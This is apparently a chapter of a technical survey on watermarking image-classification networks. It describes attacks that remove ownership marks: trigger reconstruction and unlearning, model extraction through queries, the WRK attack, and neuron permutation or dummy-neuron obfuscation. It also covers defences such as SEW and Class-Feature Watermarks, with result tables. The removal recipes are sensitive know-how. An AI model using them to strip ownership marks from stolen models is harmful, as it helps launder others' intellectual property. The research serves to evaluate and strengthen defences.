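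**Detecting a shared label.** If all trigger images have the same label, the attacker should make the network unlearn only images of that class. To check for this, the attacker adds random noise to the recovered images and to the network's weights, then measures the fraction of each class's images that keep their label. This fraction should be higher for a class that also contains the trigger images, because the network was trained on more varied examples of that class, and more often. Lu and colleagues prove this for a simple linear classifier, provided the trigger images are varied and frequent enough. On CIFAR-10, the attacker assumes a shared label if the highest fraction exceeds the next highest by more than 0.4.

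When Lu and colleagues made the attack treat Adi's mark as if it had a single label, the mark survived almost intact. When the attack instead treated a single shared label as several, it still removed the mark and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most three points. Because the first mistake was worse, they set the limit high.

**Splitting.** Most recovered images resemble ordinary pictures of their class more than trigger images, and unlearning them all would harm the network. The attacker therefore finds the units in the second-to-last layer that respond strongly and steadily across the batch, measured by mean activation divided by standard deviation. These units presumably help recognize ordinary pictures of the class. The attacker uses the half of the images that activate them least in place of the trigger images, and the other half in place of ordinary pictures.

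**Unlearning.** The attacker fine-tunes the model for ten epochs. If the trigger images share one label, the attacker gives their stand-ins random other labels and keeps the labels of the stand-ins for ordinary pictures, so the attack needs no real pictures. If the trigger images have several labels, the two kinds of recovered image are harder to tell apart, so the attacker discards the stand-ins for ordinary pictures and needs real pictures to maintain accuracy. The attacker then gives the stand-ins for trigger images the label of the least stable class, or of the next least stable if they are already in that class.

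### How well Neural Dehydration worked

Nine of the ten schemes also appear in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The tenth, Piracy, sets certain pixels to extreme values, in positions that depend on the owner's signature, and gives all its trigger images one label. Lu and colleagues report scores rescaled by the formula from Lukas and colleagues. Converted back, the percentages of trigger labels left on CIFAR-10 are:

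| Scheme | Decision threshold | 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures | 2,000 unlabelled CIFAR-100 pictures | No pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 10.4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Noise | 47.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 9.3 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Piracy | 19.7 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Jia | 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Adi | 14.3 | 13 | 31 | – |
| Frontier Stitching | 21.0 | 12 | 17 | – |
| Exp | 13.4 | 7 | 13 | – |
| Encoder | 14.5 | 8 | 9 | – |
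| Mark | 13.8 | 9 | 13 | – |

With 1,000 labelled pictures, or 2% of the training set, the attack pushed all ten watermarks below their thresholds. The result for Piracy suggests that the attack does more than erase individual images, since the owner had planted 500 trigger images and the attacker unlearned only 125.

The accuracy loss depended on how the trigger images were labelled. It was between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points for the five schemes whose trigger images share a label, and up to 7.9 points for the others, with the largest loss on Adi. Lu and colleagues accept any surrogate that keeps 90 per cent of the source model's accuracy, because their attacker has so little data. Under the five-point limit on accuracy loss that Lukas and colleagues used, the attacks on the Adi and Mark schemes would have failed.

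The attack was weaker when it used pictures from CIFAR-100, which had to be labelled by the stolen network. Afterwards, the network still gave 31 of Adi's 100 abstract images their assigned random labels, far more than chance would explain. Lu and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-100 pictures activate some of the same units as the abstract images and so help to preserve the mark.

Without using any images, the attack removed all five watermarks it was designed for and lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 5.5 points. Ordinary pruning, the only competing attack that also needs no images, left the Content and Jia watermarks in place and cut the Piracy network's accuracy to 42 per cent.

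These results come from one image collection. Lu and colleagues describe their results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 as similar to these, but by their own criterion the attack with 1,000 labelled pictures succeeded against only six schemes on MNIST and three on CIFAR-100. The attack failed narrowly on MNIST, where the four surviving watermarks kept 3 to 8 per cent of their labels and counted as present only because the thresholds were below 1 per cent.

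On CIFAR-100, the watermarks were often still clearly detectable after the attack. The model with Adi's watermark still matched about 22 of 100 random trigger labels, where an unmarked model would match one, and its test accuracy fell from 75.6 to 64.8 per cent. Without real pictures, the attack removed all five watermarks on MNIST but only Piracy on CIFAR-100. With a hundred classes, the attacker has to recover a hundred batches and has only ten real pictures per class to protect the accuracy. The attack has therefore broken all ten schemes on a ten-class problem with small colour pictures, but far fewer on CIFAR-100.

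### What an owner can do about it

Lu and colleagues tried three defences against their attack. One was differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradients during training to limit how much a network can memorise about any one picture. At the strongest setting the Content mark survived completely, but the network labelled only 57 per cent of test pictures correctly.

Decoys reduced accuracy less. The owner adds 200 trigger images that share one label to a mark whose other triggers have several, so that the attacker looks in the wrong class. In both schemes tested, this preserved nearly the whole mark and lowered accuracy by about three points. A thief who suspected decoys could skip the detection step and treat every mark as having several labels, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

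The third defence used a larger trigger set to confuse the splitting step. With 5,000 trigger images, Jia's watermark stayed well above its threshold, though accuracy fell to 89.4 per cent. An attacker who has some real pictures can skip the splitting step.

In *SEW*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on Neural Dehydration, instead try to make rough copies of the trigger useless. They reason that a network with an ordinary watermark responds to a wide range of images around the real trigger, which they call approximate keys, and that each of these gives the attacker something to unlearn. If the network responded only to the exact trigger, the attacker would learn very little from a near miss.

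To measure the range, they add Gaussian noise to a trigger image and raise its standard deviation σ until the network hesitates between the planted label and the next most likely one:

σ ← σ + η · (probability of the planted label − highest other probability)

The update stops when the two probabilities are equal. A small final σ means a narrow response, or in their terms a high specificity.

SEW narrows the response during training by teaching the network to give the planted label when the trigger pattern is exact and the correct label when it is slightly off. The owner trains the network on ordinary pictures, 100 trigger images with the planted label, and 100 cover images, which are trigger images with noise added but their true labels kept. With the noise level σ fixed at 0.01, the cover images were so close to the triggers that the network learned only 53 per cent of the planted labels.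 At 1.0, they were too different from the triggers to narrow the response much. SEW therefore adjusts σ every 100 training steps to match the noise that the network tolerates on ordinary pictures.

In the main test, the trigger was a random patch of 6 by 6 pixels on CIFAR-10 pictures. The cover images reduced the noise that the watermark could tolerate from 0.3569 to 0.0364, and lowered test accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Ordinary pictures tolerated noise of 0.0653, so noise now disrupted the watermark more easily than it disrupted the network's normal responses. An attacker searching for images of the target class should therefore find ordinary features of that class before the trigger.

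Qiu and colleagues tested SEW against six attacks. Neural Cleanse, Neural Dehydration, MOTH and FeatureRE all rely on reconstructing triggers, and the other two were fine-tuning and fine-pruning. The table shows the percentage of trigger labels left on CIFAR-10 after three of them:

| | Neural Dehydration | MOTH | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patch without cover images | 2.7 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
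| SEW | 98.7 | 97.7 | 98.3 |

SEW kept 91 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 99 per cent on TinyImageNet after Neural Dehydration. Neural Cleanse recovered patterns that looked like those from an unmarked network. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning weakened the mark only at settings that also ruined the classifier's accuracy.

The comparison is fair because the two marks differ only in their cover images, and the effect is very large. It is less certain that a narrow response is the reason. ISSBA, a backdoor method that gives each picture its own faint pattern, had almost the same noise tolerance as SEW, at 0.0371, yet Neural Dehydration cut it to 4 per cent. Exp tolerated three times as much noise and kept 89 per cent. Qiu and colleagues attribute Exp's survival to the special weighting it uses in training, and accept that specificity is one factor among several.

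The result for Exp also conflicts with the earlier one. In tests by Lu and colleagues on a ResNet-18, Neural Dehydration left Exp with 7 per cent of its labels and Mark with 9 per cent. In tests by Qiu and colleagues on a VGG16, Exp kept 89 per cent and Mark 93 per cent. The attack may need retuning when the network design changes. If so, some of SEW's success could be due to the attack being poorly tuned, although the same attack did remove the patch without cover images.

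None of the six attacks was designed against SEW. Qiu and colleagues do consider a thief who knows how SEW works, but only one who adds noise to every incoming picture to disrupt the exact trigger. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut the trigger responses to 15 per cent, but it also cut test accuracy from 93 to 63 per cent, which would make the service hard to sell. Qiu and colleagues left out model extraction, arguing that anyone with enough data for it would rather train their own network. They also did not test WRK, a removal attack that needs no reconstruction, or any adaptive removal attack. For example, a thief who knew that the trigger was a small random patch could follow Lee and colleagues, generate many pictures with such patches and search them for the planted response.

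## Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can only query a classifier can still train a copy on the labels it returns. The copy starts from its own weights, so a message hidden in the source model's weights cannot carry over. A trigger set is part of the source model's behaviour, but the attacker copies that behaviour only on the images they submit. Two networks can agree on every ordinary photograph and still label a hundred abstract trigger images differently, so training on ordinary photographs does not determine how the copy will label the trigger set.

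A linear model shows how a copy can miss the watermark. Suppose the source model computes 3a + 5b from two inputs, and b is zero in every query. The copier can learn the 3 from the outputs, but not the 5. If the owner's trigger is a = 0, b = 1, the source model outputs 5. A copy whose weights both started at zero outputs 0, because no query changed its second weight. For the trigger a = 1, b = 1, which overlaps with the queries, the copy outputs 3 instead of 8. The same thing happens in deep networks when trigger images and ordinary pictures activate different units.

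### How attackers train the copy

In plain retraining, the attacker trains a new network from scratch on the source model's class probabilities, using the owner's design and settings. Lukas and colleagues also tried a different design, DenseNet-121 instead of a ResNet, reasoning that a less similar copy is less likely to inherit the watermark.

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. The attacker divides the raw scores by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

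pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 4, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. The copy therefore learns more about how the source model ranks the less likely classes. Lukas and colleagues list distillation as a white-box attack because it uses the raw scores, but an attacker who receives all the probabilities can compute the same softened probabilities from their logarithms.

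Transfer learning starts from a network that somebody else trained for another task. These tests used a ResNet-101 that Google published in 2017. It had been trained on Open Images, a large collection of photographs. The attacker replaces its output layer, trains only the new layer for 300 batches, and then trains the whole network for five epochs on the source model's answers. The early layers can already detect useful shapes and textures, so the copy has less to learn from the source model.

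Knockoff Nets is for an attacker who has no pictures of the right kind. The attacker sends the source model pictures from another collection, in this case 1.7 million from Open Images, and trains a copy from scratch on the model's answers.

Lukas and colleagues designed the last method, smooth retraining, against DAWN, which hides its mark in occasional false answers. The attacker submits three versions of each picture, for example cropped or flipped, and trains the copy on the average of the three answers. If DAWN falsified 1 per cent of answers and treated each version as a new picture, about 1,470 of 50,000 pictures would get one false answer out of three, and only about 15 would get two or more. With one false answer, the average still gives about two thirds of the weight to the right class. The attack works only if DAWN fails to recognise the versions as the same picture, because otherwise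 it would give the same false label to all three.

### Which marks survived

The table lists the datasets on which each mark survived. An attack also counts as a failure if the copy lost more than five points of accuracy.

| Scheme | Retraining | Different design | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, Unrelated, Adi | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Uchida, DeepMarks, DeepSigns | Neither | Neither | Neither |
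| Noise | Neither | Neither | ImageNet |
| Jia | Both | ImageNet | Neither |
| Frontier Stitching | ImageNet | ImageNet | Neither |
| BlackMarks | Neither (disputed) | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| DAWN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (disputed) |

The two disputed entries are in Lukas and colleagues' table, and both conflict with the text of their study. On DAWN, they write that transfer learning removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, but also that only smooth retraining removed DAWN there. The second statement is more specific and agrees with the table, so it is probably correct. Transfer learning would then have removed ten of the eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet.

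According to the text, the BlackMarks mark survived retraining, but according to the table it did not. The text is more likely to be right for ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues write that they skipped the slower extraction attacks on ImageNet if retraining or transfer learning had already removed a mark. Yet they name one of those slower attacks, adversarial training from scratch, as the one that defeated BlackMarks. They would have had no reason to run it if retraining had worked. I can find nothing that settles the question for CIFAR-10, but transfer learning removed the mark there anyway.

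Jia's scheme, which was designed to resist extraction, survived retraining on both datasets but not transfer learning. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the watermark is in low-level features, which a copy doesn't have to learn if it starts with another network's features. The transfer-learning copy also had a different architecture and trained on the source model's answers for only five epochs, so we can't tell from their tests which difference mattered most. On ImageNet, changing the architecture alone didn't remove the watermark.

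For the three schemes that mark weights or activations, whether a watermark counts as removed depends partly on how removal is defined. Uchida's key fits a layer of a certain shape, and a network with a different architecture may have no such layer.

Knockoff Nets did much worse than the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, all seven trigger-set marks survived it, probably in part because a large and varied collection includes pictures that resemble the trigger images, so the model's answers pass on some of the planted behaviour. On ImageNet, no mark counted as removed, but only because the copies were too inaccurate for a removal to count. A mark in the source model's weights can't have survived in a network trained from scratch on other pictures.

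No single attack removed every mark on ImageNet, so Lukas and colleagues combined two. They followed transfer learning with label smoothing, which mixes each answer with a uniform distribution. With ten classes and their weight of 0.3, an answer of 100 per cent "cat" becomes 73 per cent "cat" and 3 per cent for each other class. This trains the copy to give less confident answers, including for the planted labels. The combination removed all eleven marks on both datasets, so a thief wouldn't need to know which of these schemes the owner had used.

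### What extraction costs

The attacker needs unlabelled pictures of the right kind. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues found that retraining needed about 20,000 pictures and transfer learning about 5,000. On ImageNet, a successful attack needed at least 500,000, and transfer learning lost its advantage once the attacker had more than 250,000. On both datasets, retraining needed about 40 per cent as many pictures as the owner's training set contained.

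A better starting network could reduce these numbers. Lukas and colleagues cite networks pre-trained on up to 300 million pictures, which other researchers had adapted to ImageNet with as few as ten examples per class.

Computing time cost little even then. Renting a Tesla P100 graphics processor cost $0.43 an hour, so training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch, which took 100 hours, cost $43. Transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. A saving of $33 is too small to motivate theft, so the thief's real gain is the labels. Lukas and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness shouldn't depend on the attacker being short of computing power, as the claims for some schemes do.

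The estimate leaves out the queries. Half a million queries could be expensive if the service charges for each one, and the owner might notice them. Smooth retraining requires three times as many.

### Extraction with fewer ordinary pictures

The attacker in the study by Lee and colleagues has only 5,000 ordinary pictures for CIFAR-10 and fills out the set with pictures from another collection. For extraction, the attacker uses this set to train a new network of the same design from scratch. The table gives the percentage of trigger labels that the copies returned when the attacker didn't know the scheme:

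| Scheme | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 99.8 | 100 | 95.3 |
| Jia | 99.9 | 75.8 | 52.0 |
| Adi | 41.0 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Frontier Stitching | 23.0 | 70.0 | 8.0 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Content | 82.9 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Mark | 11.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| DeepSigns | 10.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

On TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, the copies lost so much accuracy that Lee and colleagues consider the attack ineffective for tasks with many classes. Across all 55 networks, extraction removed 16 marks at the 10 per cent threshold and 26 at the 80 per cent threshold. Fine-tuning removed more, 19 and 36, and seldom left a network too inaccurate to use. But where the copies were accurate enough to use, extraction usually damaged the mark more than fine-tuning did.

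The added pictures may explain why Unrelated did so well. The network's owner trains it to put pictures from a foreign collection in one class, so it may also put some of the attacker's foreign pictures there, and the copy may learn the rule from those answers. The mark didn't survive when Lukas's attacker retrained on ordinary pictures alone. If an attacker is short of suitable pictures, adding foreign ones improves the copy but can also transfer the mark to it.

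Ordinary-looking triggers aren't enough for a watermark to survive copying. Exp's trigger images resemble the training pictures, yet the copies returned at most 2 per cent of the planted labels on any dataset. The attacker's pictures presumably taught the copies the correct labels for such images instead of the planted ones.

In Jia's CIFAR-10 result, the copy returned the planted label for 52 per cent of the trigger images, but the source model had done so for only 15.5 per cent. The copy is very unlikely to have inherited most of its 52 per cent from the source model. A less accurate network may confuse the two classes more often, so measuring how much of the 52 per cent is evidence of copying would require a comparison with an unmarked model of similar accuracy.

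### Entangling the mark with the task

Jia's remedy is to make trigger images and ordinary pictures activate the same units, so that a copy trained on one kind also learns the response to the other. Researchers later tried other ways to link the two.

Kim and colleagues proposed margin-based watermarking in 2023. During training, the owner alters each trigger image in the direction that most lowers the network's confidence in the planted label, and trains the network to give that label anyway. This pushes the decision boundary away from the trigger image. A copy will never reproduce the boundary exactly, but if the margin is wide, it can still give the trigger image the planted label.

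MEA-Defender, which Lv and colleagues published in 2024, makes each trigger image by combining two ordinary pictures from different classes. An extra loss term keeps the network's outputs for these images within the range of its outputs for ordinary pictures. A thief who copies the ordinary task should then also copy the parts that make up the watermark.

*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested these schemes, Jia's scheme, and Blend, an older backdoor that lays a faint pattern over the whole picture. It used two extraction attacks, MExMI and ActiveThief, in which the attacker sends the model selected pictures from a pool instead of all of them. The pool held 5 per cent of CIFAR-10's training pictures and pictures from ImageNet, and the attacker could make 25,000 queries. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10, where an unmarked model was 93.6 per cent accurate.

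| Scheme | Test accuracy of source model | Trigger labels: source model | Copy by MExMI | Copy by ActiveThief | Unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia | 92.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 17.5 |
| MEA-Defender | 85.9 | 96.5 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 1.0 |
| Blend | 93.6 | 99.9 | 43.0 | 39.4 | 1.5 |
| Margin-based | 73.8 | 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Jia's mark and MEA-Defender passed to the copies almost intact, though MEA-Defender lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by nearly eight points. Jia's mark was also far stronger here than in Jia's own CIFAR-10 experiments, perhaps because trigger images made up 5 per cent of the training data. The margin-based mark didn't transfer at all, but this is a poor test of the idea because the source model had lost about 20 points of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues attribute that loss to a conflict with data augmentation (training on randomly altered pictures).

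The Blend mark never transferred to the copies. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the copies returned about 60 per cent of the planted labels for Jia's mark and about 70 per cent for MEA-Defender.

To compare such schemes, Xiao and colleagues propose a measure of entanglement. Let aₗ be the average activations in layer l for the trigger images, and bₗ the average for ordinary pictures. The measure is the cosine similarity of the two in whichever layer it is lowest:

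RE = minₗ |aₗ · bₗ| / (‖aₗ‖ ‖bₗ‖)

If the averages in one layer are (3, 1) and (1, 3), their similarity is 6/10 = 0.6. If another layer gives 0.2, then RE is 0.2. RE takes the minimum because the idea is that one layer where the two kinds of image have nothing in common is enough to stop the mark from passing to the copy.

A proof for linear models supports this. A linear copy answers any input with a weighted sum of the answers it was trained on, so it can't reproduce an answer at right angles to all of them. For deep networks, the claim that the least similar layer sets the limit is argued but not proved. In tests on seven kinds of watermark and backdoor, the copies' trigger responses dropped sharply when RE was below 0.3. The type of trigger mattered little, and even a simple sticker on the picture transferred well when RE was high enough.

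Xiao and colleagues also argue that entangled marks are harder to remove by fine-tuning, pruning or reconstructing the triggers. Earlier research had linked resistance to these attacks to the overlap between the gradients for trigger images and ordinary images. Xiao and colleagues derive a lower bound on this overlap from RE, assuming that a certain product of gradient signals from two different images is never negative. That assumption can fail in networks with several hidden layers, so the bound explains why entanglement might help but doesn't guarantee that it will.

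### Removing the mark after extraction

A thief who has extracted a copy holds its weights, and can go on to attack any mark that came with it. Xiao and colleagues designed an attack called WRK for this situation. It exploits the way owners usually make trigger images, by adding a pattern to an ordinary picture and giving the result another label. Somewhere between the original picture and the altered one there must be a decision boundary. WRK disturbs the boundaries around ordinary pictures without trying to find out what the pattern looks like:

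1. Take a small set of labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10 the attacker has 2,500, or 5 per cent of the training set.
2. Alter some of them by the fast gradient sign method, using a large step, and give each altered picture a random label.
3. Reset the copy's last layer to new starting weights.
4. Fine-tune the copy on the ordinary and altered pictures together, with the loss

L = cross-entropy + α (w · w₀)

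where w holds the last layer's current weights and w₀ those it had before the attack. The second term gets smaller as w turns away from w₀, so it discourages the network from rebuilding its old last layer. This part comes from FST, an earlier backdoor-removal method. Ordinary adversarial training also uses altered pictures, but it makes small changes and keeps the correct labels, which hardly moves the boundaries.

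On the source model itself, as if a thief had stolen the file, the WRK attack lowered the trigger response rate of Jia's watermark by about 91 percentage points and accuracy by only 0.54 points. On a copy made from the model's answers, it lowered the trigger response rate from 99.65 to 5.88 per cent and accuracy from 89.15 to 88.51 per cent.

The next table separates the two parts of the attack. It gives the percentage of planted labels that the CIFAR-10 source models still returned.

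| Scheme | No attack | Altered pictures only | Last-layer shift only | WRK | Unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia | 99.9 | 12.3 | 23.6 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| MEA-Defender | 96.5 | 72.2 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Blend | 99.9 | 45.2 | 57.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |

Most of the attack's effect on Jia's mark comes from the altered pictures, as the theory predicts. They have little effect on MEA-Defender, possibly because its triggers combine two pictures and so aren't small variations on one. The last-layer shift alone is slightly more effective there. The attack clearly needs both parts only against Blend.

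Xiao and colleagues write that WRK brought every mark below the level of an unmarked model, but their figures show this only for Jia's mark and the margin-based one. MEA-Defender still returned 7.6 per cent of the planted labels, nearly eight times the rate of an unmarked model. An owner with many trigger images might still have a case, depending on how much that rate varies among unmarked models.

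They also overstate their case when they say that eight earlier attacks fail against entangled marks. BTI-DBF, an older attack that reconstructs triggers, cut Jia's mark on the source model to 12.7 per cent, which is below the unmarked rate. On extracted copies, FST did slightly better than WRK, leaving 5.31 per cent, although it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 0.6 for WRK. WRK did much better than both on ImageNette, where it left 11 per cent of the responses in the source model, compared with 69 per cent for FST and 93 per cent for BTI-DBF.

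A thief would also have to choose the right settings without the owner's trigger images to test them on. With one combination of settings that Xiao and colleagues tried, Jia's mark kept 91 per cent of its responses. Tripling the step size cut that to 8 per cent. Their description of the setup gives a step size of about 1.5 and an α of about 0.05, but their test of different settings uses step sizes of 0.01 to 0.05 and values of α up to 1.5. They most likely swapped the two symbols in one place. The discrepancy matters to anyone repeating the attack, because the attack depends on making large changes.

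### Class-Feature Watermarks

Xiao and colleagues then designed the Class-Feature Watermark, which lacks the weakness that WRK exploits. It assigns a single label to unaltered pictures from several classes outside the network's task. For CIFAR-10, the trigger set was 150 pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that CIFAR-10 lacks. No trigger image is a changed version of an ordinary picture, so WRK has no boundary between the two to disturb. The trigger set closely resembles that of the Unrelated scheme, and the main novelty is in the training and the ownership test.

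After embedding the mark, the owner fine-tunes the network with two extra terms:

L = L₀ − λ₁ · RepS + λ₂ · CD²

Here L₀ preserves the network's ordinary answers and the planted labels. RepS is the sum, over the later layers, of the cosine similarity between the average activations for trigger images and those for ordinary images, so raising it increases entanglement.

CD² is meant to ensure that the trigger images still share a label after a thief copies or fine-tunes the network. Xiao and colleagues approximate the network with a linear one and conclude that such training mostly changes its outputs along the directions in which the activations for ordinary pictures vary most. CD² therefore measures how far apart the trigger images are along those directions. Suppose the activations for ordinary pictures vary only along the first of two axes. Two trigger images with activations (2, 5) and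 (2, 1) differ only along the second, so a change in the weight on the first axis shifts the network's output for both by the same amount. Their label may change, but both images should get the same new label.

After the WRK attack on a marked CIFAR-10 network, many trigger images moved from the planted label, class 0, to class 3. The ownership test therefore counts trigger images in either class. Xiao and colleagues found that the second class tends to be the one whose main direction of variation is most opposed to that of the planted class, so the owner can predict it. The owner should name it before seeing the suspect model's answers, because choosing the most common class afterwards would make false accusations more likely.

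Unmarked models normally assign the trigger images to many different classes. But they may put them all in one class if the images are too unlike those of the ordinary task, so the owner claims ownership only if the similarity score between the trigger images and the ordinary images exceeds 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table gives the percentage of trigger images in the two classes. CIFAR-20 consists of the CIFAR-100 pictures sorted into 20 broad classes.

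| Pictures | Extraction attack | Copy before WRK | Copy after WRK | Unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MExMI | 94.0 | 79.3 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ActiveThief | 88.0 | 74.7 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-20 | MExMI | 85.3 | 70.7 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-20 | ActiveThief | 81.3 | 64.7 | 6.7 |
| ImageNette | MExMI | 86.7 | 76.7 | 11.4 |
| ImageNette | ActiveThief | 83.3 | 73.3 | 11.4 |

Xiao and colleagues report that the copies kept at least 70.15 per cent after both attacks, but one entry in their table is lower, at 64.67 per cent. When only the planted label is counted, as in tests of other schemes, the copies kept 56 to 66 per cent on the three image datasets. All of these figures are far above those for unmarked models. The older marks scored at most 22 per cent on copies after WRK, even when two classes were counted. The new mark lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20 and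 by 2.7 on ImageNette. It also carried over to copies with a different design.

Entanglement is only part of the explanation. Without either extra term, RE was 0.19 and the copies still gave the planted label for 57 per cent of the trigger images. With CD² alone, RE fell to 0.04, yet the share of trigger images given the planted label rose to 69 per cent. If the least similar layer set the limit, hardly any of the mark should have reached these copies. It may have reached them because the attacker's pool contained ImageNet pictures from outside the task, while RE compares the trigger images only with pictures from inside it. RepS raised the share to 92 per cent. Replacing RepS with Jia's entanglement loss gave 73 per cent and lowered accuracy by three points.

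The new mark's survival against WRK is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same team built both and the mark by design lacks the feature that WRK exploits. Two older attacks, Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF, did more damage to the CIFAR-10 copies made with MExMI, leaving 72.7 per cent where WRK left 79.3. A harder test would be an attacker who knows how the mark works and trains the copy to give random labels to many pictures from outside the task. The adaptive extraction attack by Lee and colleagues used generated images in much the same way and removed the Unrelated mark on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues also report no test against transfer learning followed by label smoothing, the combination that removed all eleven earlier marks.

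## Attacks on marks in weights and activations

To read a mark in the weights or activations, the owner multiplies a list of numbers from inside the network by a secret matrix. This works only if each number is still in the position it had when the owner embedded the mark. But an attacker who has the model file can rearrange the weights in many ways without changing the network's outputs.

### Reordering the neurons

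An attacker can swap two neurons in a way that changes the mark but not the network's output. For example, suppose both neurons in a layer receive the input 1. The first multiplies it by 3 and the second by 1, so the activations are 3 and 1. The next layer multiplies these by 2 and 5 and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. If the attacker swaps the neurons, along with the two weights that follow them, the activations become 1 and 3, and the output is still 1 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. But if the owner's key has the row (1, −1), the sum changes from 3 − 1 = 2 to 1 − 3 = −2, which changes the bit from 1 to 0.

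A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. In many networks the attacker can also rescale individual neurons. ReLU, a common non-linear function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the output.

Lukas and colleagues used random reordering, which they call feature permutation, as an adaptive attack on *DeepSigns*. It removed the mark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with no accuracy loss and almost no computing time. *DeepSigns* stores its message in a layer's average activations, and reordering the layer shuffles those averages. The other ten schemes withstood the attack.

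The averaging in Uchida's scheme and *DeepMarks* protects against reordering the marked layer's filters, but not the previous layer's. Each filter in the marked layer has a separate slice of weights for every channel it receives. If the attacker reorders the previous layer's filters, they must reorder these slices to match, which also reorders the list of means.

Lukas and colleagues probably didn't see this because of the layer they marked. It had 432 weights on CIFAR-10 and 9,408 on ImageNet. These counts match the first layer of each network (16 filters of 3 × 3 × 3 weights and 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3). A first layer takes the picture's red, green and blue values as input, so there is no earlier layer to reorder.

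De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) got a worse result for owners in *A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness*. They tested three schemes on four networks, for image classification, image segmentation and video coding, and none of the schemes survived permutation. They call permutation a geometric attack, a term from image watermarking. Rotating or cropping a picture can leave the mark intact but move it away from the place where it is read.

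### Adding neurons that change nothing

An attacker can also change the number of neurons. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, describe three kinds of dummy neuron, which leave the network's output exactly as it was:

- NeuronZero adds a neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.
- NeuronClique adds several neurons with the same incoming weights, and outgoing weights that add up to zero.
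- NeuronSplit replaces a real neuron with several that share its incoming weights. Their outgoing weights add up to those of the original.

The attacker could add a clique of two neurons to the two-neuron layer, each with an incoming weight of 4. With outgoing weights of 7 and −7, they contribute 28 − 28 = 0. The attacker could also split the first neuron, whose outgoing weight is 2, into two neurons with outgoing weights of 6 and −4. These contribute 18 − 12 = 6, the same as the original neuron.

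The attacker then rescales the new neurons and shuffles them among the old ones. Enlarging the filters with extra values that cancel out disguises the new neurons further. The attack needs no training, images or knowledge of the watermarking scheme.

Yan and colleagues tested nine schemes: seven in image classifiers, one in an image generator and one in a network that writes captions. For eight of them, the owner's verification program stopped working because the list of numbers no longer fitted the secret matrix. That would be a weak form of removal, since an expert could repair the program. Before reading the mark, Yan and colleagues therefore cut each layer back to its original size by dropping the neurons with the smallest average weights.

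Most of the marks were still unreadable. In most cases, adding less than 5 per cent more neurons, all of them dummies, pushed the share of wrong bits past the decision threshold, and every network performed exactly as well as before. When the attacker added 50 per cent more neurons to a network marked with DeepIPR, 51 per cent of the bits were wrong and the owner's message, "this is my signature", became random characters.

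The exception was Lottery, which hides a QR code in the pattern of weights the owner pruned. Yan and colleagues write that it remained robust after the owner trimmed the layers, but they conclude elsewhere that all nine schemes failed.

### Undoing the changes

Some dummy neurons are easy to find. Yan and colleagues looked for them with two standard outlier-detection methods, which caught those made by NeuronZero most easily. Those made by NeuronSplit were the hardest to detect because their weights are similar to those of real neurons.

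An owner who knows how the attack works can do better. Dummy neurons from the same group have incoming weights that are proportional to one another, however the attacker has rescaled them. The owner starts at the first layer, merges any such neurons and adds up their outgoing weights. If the total is zero, the owner deletes the merged neuron. Repeating this layer by layer removed all the dummy neurons in the tests, but it didn't bring back the marks:

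| Scheme | Where the mark is | Wrong bits allowed (%) | Wrong bits after the repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | Weights | 43.9 | 46.5 |
| RIGA | Weights | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Greedy Residuals | Weights | 43.8 | 45.3 |
| IPR-GAN | Signs of normalisation weights | 42.0 | 52.3 |
| Lottery | Pattern of pruned weights | 34.5 | 37.6 |
| *DeepSigns* | Activations | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| IPR-IC | Activations | 46.2 | 49.7 |
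| DeepIPR | Secret normalisation layer | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| Passport-Aware | Secret normalisation layer | 45.8 | 50.0 |

(Yan and colleagues report rescaled error rates. The last column converts them back.)

They think the failure occurred because merging restores the number of neurons but not the original size of their weights. Oddly, Lottery did worse after this careful repair than after the crude trimming.

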